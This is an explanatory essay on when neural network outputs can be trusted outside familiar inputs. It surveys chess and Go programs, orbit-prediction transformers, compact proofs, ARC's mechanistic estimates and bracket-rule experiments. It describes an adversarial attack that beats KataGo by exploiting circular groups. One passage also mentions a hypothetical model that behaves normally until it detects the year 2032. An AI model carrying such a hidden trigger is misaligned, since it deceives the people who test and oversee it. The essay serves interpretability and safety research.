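| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |

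The network almost always followed the rules on the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles. Its only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which a player may not move because this would expose the king to attack, and it made this mistake in just 4 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece. This could happen if the network mostly learned how each piece moves, since a pin depends on the whole line between the attacker and the king.

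The network's choice of moves is harder to judge, because agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves there are. At the start of a game, several openings are about equally good, so a player can easily choose a sound move that is not Stockfish's first choice. The puzzles avoid this problem because they usually have only one good move. Unfamiliar positions lowered the network's score on the puzzles by less than three percentage points. Part of the large drop on other boards with surplus pieces may therefore come from positions in which many moves would win.

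That explanation does not work for the boards crowded with knights and rooks. With nine knights and three rooks, White has roughly 70 legal moves. Choosing among these at random would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and one of its top ten about 14% of the time, which is close to the network's results. The network had still learned how the pieces move, so someone could reasonably rely on it there for a move that is probably legal, but not for a good one.

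Results from whole games are less extreme. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. But against people and programs on the website Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because people also rely on memorised openings, which are less useful in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way in both games. Comparing the network with human players could therefore hide a weakness it shares with them.

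Horde, another variant, changes the aim as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns, so even a perfect method for checkmating would be useless to the network when it plays Black. The network made legal moves 96% of the time but came last in its tournament, with a Lichess rating higher than that of only 8.4% of players.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in 2024 that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess network, represents the best moves for later turns, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This is evidence that the network looks ahead. Looking ahead is a better basis for trusting a chess move than matching familiar patterns, but a player can look ahead and still misjudge the resulting position, so this evidence also doesn't establish that the network's moves are sound.

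### Circular groups in Go

The chess network failed worst on bizarre boards that nobody would expect it to handle, but Go programs have a serious weakness on boards that arise through ordinary legal play. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human player.

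In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent was not a strong player in general, and human amateurs could beat it. Its main method was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups and then surround the ring. KataGo overestimated the ring's safety and defended it too late. The same method worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

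KataGo's record against people and other programs did not reveal this weakness. Its wins were good evidence that it played well in the positions strong players usually reach, but the attack deliberately produced others. A user who knew about the weakness could easily check for boards with large rings and exclude them from the domain of soundness, but nobody knew to do so until the attack had worked.

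Later attempts to repair the weakness had limited success. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. Removing only the known bad cases from D would therefore have left it too large, because it would still have included the new attacks.

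The internal cause is less clear. One conjecture is that the network judges whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information could travel all the way round and be counted twice, making the group look safer than it is. This heuristic would be sound for chains and branches but not for loops. KataGo's usual convolutional network does combine information from neighbouring points. But Tseng and colleagues tested a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, and it was vulnerable too, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Confirming the conjecture would require finding the signal inside the network and showing that changing it corrects the judgement of the ring.

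### A planet's path and the force behind it

With planetary orbits, the dispute is about which world model a network has learned. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other kinds of motion. For two bodies with masses m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> at a distance r, the force is proportional to

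m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. To see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions.

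The formulas made no physical sense, and each sample of solar systems gave a different one. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers trained a model that received the true masses, speeds and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that the network does not work out orbits from a usable representation of force. Its predictions of the orbits were still extremely accurate. The bad formulas describe its answers to a new question, which it learned to answer from additional examples. Someone could rely on the network for the next position of a planet in a similar solar system but would have no reason to trust it about forces.

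Vafa and colleagues found a similar limit in networks trained on Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on a small number of labelled games, then checked how they labelled other games. A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 on this test, no better than a transformer with no earlier training on Othello. All the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often had some discs wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

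This is compatible with the probes that read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly, because the networks were different and the experiments measured different things. Further training shows which information a network draws on when it learns something new. A network can represent every disc and still generalise mainly from the list of legal moves. That list is enough to predict the next legal move, but not to decide which player has more discs.

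### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins per axis, and each bin had its own randomly initialised code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for distant bins. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network and found that its codes captured only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

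Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates directly. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, sometimes sending the planet into the sun, so they added noise to the positions during training to make the networks more robust. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use, and this determined what the probes found.

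| Quantity read by a linear probe | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

Here R² is the share of the variation that the probe can account for. A network with a long context apparently fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done. A network that receives only two positions has too little history for this, but it has enough to use Newton's laws. The two positions show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving. For a short time step Δt, and a sun of fixed mass at the origin, the next position is approximately

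r<sub>next</sub> = 2r<sub>now</sub> − r<sub>before</sub> − (GM r<sub>now</sub> / |r<sub>now</sub>|³) Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has moved from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (0.960, 0.397). Subtracting (0.039, 0.008) for the sun's pull gives (0.921, 0.389), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

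The probes show that the force can be decoded from one network and the ellipse from the other, but not that the networks use these quantities. To find out whether they do, someone could change the force inside the short-context network and test whether the predicted path bends by the corresponding amount. If the long-context network uses the ellipse, editing it should move the planet's predicted position onto the new curve.

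The Newtonian network is not more accurate on familiar orbits either. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A single planet orbiting a fixed sun follows an ellipse, so both methods are right in principle for every orbit in the training data, and no test on such orbits, however large, could show that either is wrong.

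The two methods would give different predictions if a collision knocked the planet onto a different ellipse. A network that fits one curve to the last 100 positions would combine points from both orbits until the old points dropped out of its context. The short-context network would need only two positions from after the collision. If the new orbit is within the range of its training data, those two positions are a familiar input, even though the planet's full history is not.

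If there were a second star, a network that fits an ellipse would fail because the planet's path would no longer be one, and a network that had learned only the pull of one sun would fail because it would leave out the other star's. Knowing that a network calculates a force is therefore not enough to justify relying on it wherever Newton's laws hold. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has found the governing mechanism to do better far outside its training data, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

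## How complete an explanation must be to beat testing

The orbit networks predicted familiar orbits accurately before anyone knew which method they used, and some philosophers think that such a record is all a user needs. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) defends this view for computer simulations and calls it computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. On this view, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's result even if nobody can follow all the simulation's steps, as long as they have evidence that it is reliable. Such evidence includes comparisons with measurements, tests of whether the results hold under small changes in the assumptions, a history of success, and expert judgement.

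Alex John London (2019) argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors should ask for good evidence that a model is accurate at a particular task, and should not prefer a less accurate model just because they can understand it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood.

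The main reply is that a record, like the rule of three, covers only further inputs from the same source. But a partial explanation can also leave out the part that matters for a new case. Aspirin's long record in adults did not reveal its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. John Vane's 1971 explanation of how aspirin relieves pain did not reveal it either. Researchers found the link about a decade later, when they compared children who had Reye's syndrome with children who had had similar illnesses without developing it, and saw that more of the first group had taken aspirin.

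A reliabilist can therefore answer that if a population is unfamiliar, the model should be tested on it. This works if someone knows in advance how the inputs will change and can collect examples. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, points out that people who don't know why a network works also don't know which changes to its inputs would make it fail, so they don't know what to test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No ordinary test would include that trigger. An explanation of the model might reveal it, but only if it covered the part of the model that detects the date.

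### Turning an explanation into a proof

We can measure how much an explanation covers by trying to prove something with it. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers could test all 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The transformers got 99.92% right on average.

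The networks find the largest number by giving it the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 48, 12, 7, the 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 48, and the other two get almost none. Even in 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. The networks then copy, raising each number's output score according to the attention it received.

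The weights also show that copying is dependable only for numbers above about 6. Only one random sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so errors on these sequences would hardly affect a test score. Someone who trusted the 99.92% and used the network only on these small numbers might get many wrong answers. Anyone who had examined the copying step would know to test these sequences separately.

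To turn this explanation into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a number from a network's weights. They proved separately that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. It is therefore a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences, without the 5% chance of error usually accepted when testing on a random sample. A proof is compact if the calculation is short.

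The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation, but the number of sequences grows too fast for larger problems. A shorter program, the cubic proof, uses the fact that the network's attention and copying steps treat each number in the sequence separately. The difference between the right answer's score and any other answer's score is (apart from a common scaling factor) a sum with one term for each number. In the earlier example, 50, 48, 12, 7, replacing the two middle numbers with 48, 48 or with 12, 12 gives two simpler sequences. The sum for the original sequence is the average of the sums for these two, so if 50 scores highest in both, it must also score highest in the original. The order of the numbers has a small effect, for which the proof assumes the worst case. The program only has to check sequences with at most three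 different numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

Other proofs save more work by replacing parts of the network with simple approximations. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The table shows five of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2<sup>47</sup> (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
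| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with two parts simplified further | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 2<sup>22</sup> (4 million) | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof uses about four million times fewer operations than trying every sequence, and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof uses 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but lowers the bound by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues also estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the dimensions in which the network could still vary. The count is 2<sup>30</sup> when the program treats the network as a black box and 2<sup>14</sup> for the cubic proof. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding, and more faithful explanations tended to give tighter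 bounds.

Testing is still better than any of the compact proofs for someone who only wants to know the average accuracy on random sequences. A thousand random sequences would usually be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that one of these networks is more than 99% accurate. But the cubic proof also identifies a domain of soundness, because it reaches its bound by counting sequences that it has shown the network answers correctly. A user can check whether a new sequence belongs to that domain, and if it does, the guarantee holds even if the sequence comes from a source nobody tested.

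### Why small unexplained parts cost so much

A proof must be stricter than an ordinary ablation experiment, in which researchers average or remove the parts they have not explained. Gross and colleagues describe it as "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage.

Suppose 100 unexplained terms each shift an answer's score by 0.1 in an unknown direction. If the directions are unrelated, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about 1. If they all point the same way, the total is 10. When the right answer leads by 5, the network is almost certainly right in the first case and may be wrong in the second. A proof has to allow for the second case unless someone can rule it out.

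The problem gets worse when one unexplained part feeds into another. If each layer can at most double an error, ten layers could multiply it by as much as 1,024. Real errors may never grow this much, but we can't rule it out without knowing how they combine.

This explains the last row of the table. The pattern of attention in these networks is very simple, with one component about 620 times as strong as the next, but the rest still matters to the proof. When Gross and colleagues used a crude limit on the damage that the leftover parts could do, the proved accuracy fell from 61.0% to 0.0003%, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. The networks' actual accuracy and the approximations to their main parts were unchanged. Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of errors that have no known structure as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

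### Using proofs to test explanations

The same method can help decide between competing explanations. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how networks learn to combine reorderings of a list. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine the 120 reorderings of five objects. They proposed a more complete explanation and turned it into a proof of the networks' accuracy. For 45% of their networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran about three times as fast as testing every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

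This is stronger evidence for the new explanation than a successful ablation would be, because the proof had to account for everything that could affect the answer. But for the other 55% of the networks, either the explanation was wrong or the proof overestimated the possible error from what it left out.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks that use the Pizza algorithm. The layer of neurons was the hard part to summarise, because neurons are nonlinear and a proof may have to check their response to each input separately. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so together the neurons approximate an integral. Mathematicians already know how to bound the error of such approximations, so a proof can bound the layer's output using computation proportional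 to the layer's number of weights.

### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC avoids the worst-case problem by giving up the guarantee. It looks for mechanistic estimates, which deduce a network's average performance from its weights and structure but can be wrong. An estimate typically assumes that unexplained terms are unrelated unless someone has found a reason to think otherwise, whereas a proof assumes that they all push in the most harmful direction.

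A mechanistic estimate also can't rest on the assumption that untested inputs will behave like tested ones, which makes it almost the opposite of reliabilism. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example similar to this one. A network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a simple analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A tester would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the 100 results provide no information about the structure that produces the remaining outputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimate should change only when someone supplies it.

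ARC judges an explanation by the quality of the estimate it supports. One of its two standards compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because its error shrinks predictably for any network, although halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling if given a suitable explanation about as long as the network's list of weights.

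A single neuron is an example of how deduction can beat testing. Suppose its inputs x and y are independent and follow the standard bell curve, and it outputs 3x + 4y when this sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is therefore exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Estimating this average with a typical error of 1% would take about 21,000 samples.

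The next layer is harder because the neuron's output no longer follows a bell curve. But in a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum is close to a bell curve again. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the remaining differences with cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first two orders give the means, variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates them layer by layer without running any inputs through the network.

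Wu and colleagues tried the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights. It beat sampling over budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which samples seldom contain. They also proved that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the method's advantage grows in proportion to the network's width.

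But these networks were untrained, and the method gets worse with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most as (L/n)<sup>K</sup>, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order of cumulant. With K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply this limit by 8<sup>3</sup>, or 512. ARC has since organised a prize contest with AIcrowd to find better methods for random networks. Because of this weakness, Hilton and colleagues raised the depth from 8 hidden layers to 32 in one round. AIcrowd calls white-box methods for trained networks "remarkably hard".

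For trained language models, analyzing their internals has so far been less successful than a good search for inputs that cause bad outputs. Hilton's team estimated the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Methods that deduced the probability from internal activations beat simple random sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the output did better still.

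### Accounting for the surprise

ARC's other standard, surprise accounting, measures whether an explanation is complete. It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss, and a fact with probability p carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise left after the explanation

Without an explanation, a trained network's high accuracy is very surprising, because almost all possible settings of its weights would do badly. An explanation reduces this surprise but may contain coincidences of its own, such as two weights that happen to be nearly equal. ARC considers a network fully understood when the remaining surprise plus the surprise of those coincidences is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights.

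The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this to a network with ten parameters. The network reads two numbers, x and then y, and must give the position of the second-largest, which with only two numbers is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand with two neurons. After reading both numbers, the first neuron holds y − x and the second holds x − y, with any negative value replaced by 0. The network picks the first position if the first neuron is above 0 and the second position if the second neuron is. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is.

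The trained network only approximates this. The difference between its two output scores is

a<sub>0</sub>x − a<sub>1</sub>y

where a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> are positive. If we plot every pair (x, y) as a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges, each with its own values of a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub>. In four of the wedges, knowing which of the two values is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. In the other two, the answers are all right only if the values are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048.

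The network therefore switches answers along a line tilted very slightly from x = y, and it makes mistakes only in the two wedges between these lines. Near 45 degrees, a difference of 1/2,048 in slope gives an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two wedges together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs follow the standard bell curve, so the points are equally likely to lie in every direction from the centre, and a full turn is 2π radians. The error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC calculated this with a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

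The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which value is larger in each of the four easy wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains afterwards. ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits of selection too, since training probably had to make the values in the last two wedges almost equal. On this basis, ARC is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network.

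Checking every wedge would not count as full understanding in a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so a list of checks would soon contain more bits than the weights. Running the checks would also take longer than sampling.

### From 32 parameters to 432

In January 2026, the largest network that ARC believed it more or less understood had 32 parameters and found the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its estimate roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC was less certain than before that its explanation was complete.

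The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out part of its method. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it. After 4 and 9, they hold 4 and 5. If the next number is 7, they change to 9 and 0, because the 7 does not set a new record. (A negative number also counts as no record, so both start from 0.)

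Three more neurons help compare the latest number with the largest of the others when one is left out. This is useful because, when the maximum is left out, the largest remaining number is the second-largest overall. ARC used this idea to build its own network, which has 22 neurons and 99% accuracy.

ARC had a plausible explanation of the network's main mechanism. It could describe what 5 of the 16 neurons do and could build a better network on the same principle. But it could not deduce the trained network's accuracy from this explanation, so finding the accuracy still required running the network and counting its mistakes. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC had not explained, and it had not worked out how the errors in its approximate descriptions add up.

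The Alignment Research Center (ARC) challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for this network that matches sampling. Some readers made progress on describing the neurons. Hilton replied to one of them that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's runs. Later in 2026, Hilton called the progress on these models "fairly marginal" and said researchers were not much closer to meeting the challenge. ARC had announced no solution by mid-November.

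### Explanations that nobody can read

If a model with 432 parameters is this hard to explain, one with hundreds of billions may seem hopeless. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour does not reduce to a few simple mechanisms. An explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out much of what such a model does. They recommend studying these models from the top down, through their overall behaviour and broad patterns in their internal representations.

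ARC accepts much of this premise, since it expects neural networks to contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully. But it denies that an explanation has to be readable. It could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided an algorithm can use it to estimate how the network behaves. ARC hopes to build such explanations during training, by recording each new structure as it forms. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

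There is still little experimental evidence for this plan. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC has mostly put aside mechanistic anomaly detection while it works on this.

A user who can't read an explanation may also have to trust the process that produced it. A compact proof avoids this because anyone can check it, whoever found it and however strange its steps. But ARC's conjecture does not require the estimating algorithm to verify the explanation it receives, because some facts about a network may depend on how training selected it and have no short proof. The user would therefore need evidence that the process producing the explanation is accurate. Part of that evidence would probably be the process's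 record on other networks, so the justification would again be partly reliabilist.

### What a partial explanation can bound

An incomplete explanation can still justify relying on particular answers if it limits how much the unexplained part can matter. Suppose someone has proved that the unexplained part of a network cannot change the difference between two answers' scores by more than 2. If the explained part puts one answer ahead of every rival by 5, that answer will win whatever the rest of the network does. If the answer leads by only 1, the user has to check it independently. Knowing what 5 of 16 neurons do gives no such limit, because the other 11 might outweigh them on some inputs.

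Knowing a model's structure can also help bound the probability of a rare failure. *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a report is one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to estimate that probability directly, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately.

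If all three conditions are necessary but may not be independent, the probability is still at most one in a million. It reaches that limit if the conditions always occur together, and the estimate of one in 10<sup>18</sup> is then too low by a factor of a trillion. The limit also depends on the source of the inputs, since a new source could make each condition common. To apply the limit to unfamiliar inputs, someone would have to explain what makes each condition hold and show that the new inputs do not make it more likely.

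## Whether an explanation found on familiar inputs holds on unfamiliar ones

A proof like Gross and colleagues' covers every input in a stated set, but most explanations of neural networks come from experiments on a sample of familiar inputs. Using one of these explanations in the global argument requires assuming that the model runs the same algorithm on unfamiliar inputs. That assumption can fail even though the weights never change, because the same weights can support several computations, and the input helps determine which of them affects the answer. A part of the network that has no effect on the answers to familiar inputs may therefore determine the answer to an unfamiliar one.

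### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have a similar problem when they experiment on animals to learn about people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle. A result from rats applies to humans only if the relevant mechanism works the same way in both. To find that out, researchers would apparently have to study the mechanism in humans, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary.

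Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Trott recounts in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that researchers knew aflatoxins caused cancer in rats but had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. An experiment on people would have been unethical.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps of the process in the animal, then compare only the stages at which the two species are likely to differ. The best stage to compare is a late one that any effect must pass through. Mice, rats and humans all begin to break down aflatoxins in similar ways, but mice then detoxify the product much more effectively than rats and humans do. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same type of mutation as cells in living rats. Researchers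 could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide without tracing the whole process in a human body.

In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) argues that this works better for explaining past effects than for predicting new ones. Free bed nets, for example, reduce malaria only if people hang them up, and some people use them for fishing instead. Statistics from a region that has never had bed nets cannot show what people there would do with them. Khosrowi also notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts that even the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's account the best analysis so far, but suggests that people can sometimes extrapolate without tracing a process.

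Relying on a model for a new input is a prediction in Khosrowi's sense. But people who study models have an advantage over biologists, because they can run the model on any new input they can obtain and look inside it as it runs. Giving people aflatoxins and watching for cancer would answer the biologists' question directly, but running a model on a new input doesn't show whether its output is right, so it still helps to know which mechanism produced it. Huang and colleagues' check, which tests one internal variable on each new prompt, resembles Steel's comparison at a late stage. The circle is harder to escape when nobody has the new inputs yet, because predictions must then rest on familiar inputs alone.

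### Two bracket rules that agree on familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether such predictions are possible. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, c(j) the number of closing brackets, and n the length of the string. A network could learn either of two rules:

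- **Counting:** accept if o(n) = c(n), so that the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** accept if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could get all of them right by either rule. The rules disagree about strings such as `())(()`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
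|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. Checking the brackets in a formula requires the nesting rule.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the rest fell in between. No one-layer network learned nesting, while two-layer networks tended towards it and three-layer networks varied widely. In an extreme case, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples changed the share of rejected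 strings by more than 90 percentage points.

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Just before the network answers, each head distributes its attention over the brackets by giving each one a weight. They looked for heads whose weights separate "violations", the positions where more brackets have closed than opened, from all other positions. In the familiar string `()))`, the third and fourth symbols are violations, so a head that gives the four symbols weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5 separates them perfectly. Such a head suggests that the network checks nesting, because a network that only counts brackets has no obvious use for the positions of violations.

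Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it made this separation on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Only 68% of all those that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head, so checking for one would miss the rest.

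In these figures, a network that rejects only 51% of the badly nested strings counts as following the nesting rule, though it would be too unreliable for checking brackets. The researchers also fitted predictors of a network's rule to 150 of the networks and tested them on the other 120. Using the presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUC-ROC of 0.85. Using the number of layers, number of heads and strength of weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) together gave 0.95, without looking inside the network.

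The attention patterns were more useful for networks trained with a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen. For these networks, predictions from the training settings scored 0.54, close to guessing, while predictions from the hierarchical heads scored 0.73.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so the models could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one to the front. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

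All 79 models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so nobody could distinguish them by their training settings. The researchers looked for heads that attend strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and found at least one in 59 models. Their figures imply that about 45 of these 59 models mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Having such a head is evidence that a model will do this, but the evidence is far too weak to justify relying on a particular model.

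### When a useful sign is not the cause

A head can help predict which rule a network follows without helping the network follow it. Li and colleagues found two main types of hierarchical head in the bracket networks. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, while sign-matching heads do so only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. In the familiar string `())(((`, only the third symbol is a violation, so a violation-detecting head attends more to that symbol and a sign-matching head attends more to the other five.

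The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads on unfamiliar strings became worse at rejecting bad nesting, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads on those strings became better. The sign-matching heads had been suppressing the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

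Some heads also changed type. Every string in the unfamiliar set ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last symbol is never a violation and a sign-matching head should attend to the other positions. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the violations. A correct description of such a head on familiar strings would have led to a wrong prediction about unfamiliar ones. Because heads changed type, the ablation result depended on how the researchers sorted them. When they sorted heads by behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The suppression appeared only when they sorted heads by behaviour on the unfamiliar strings.

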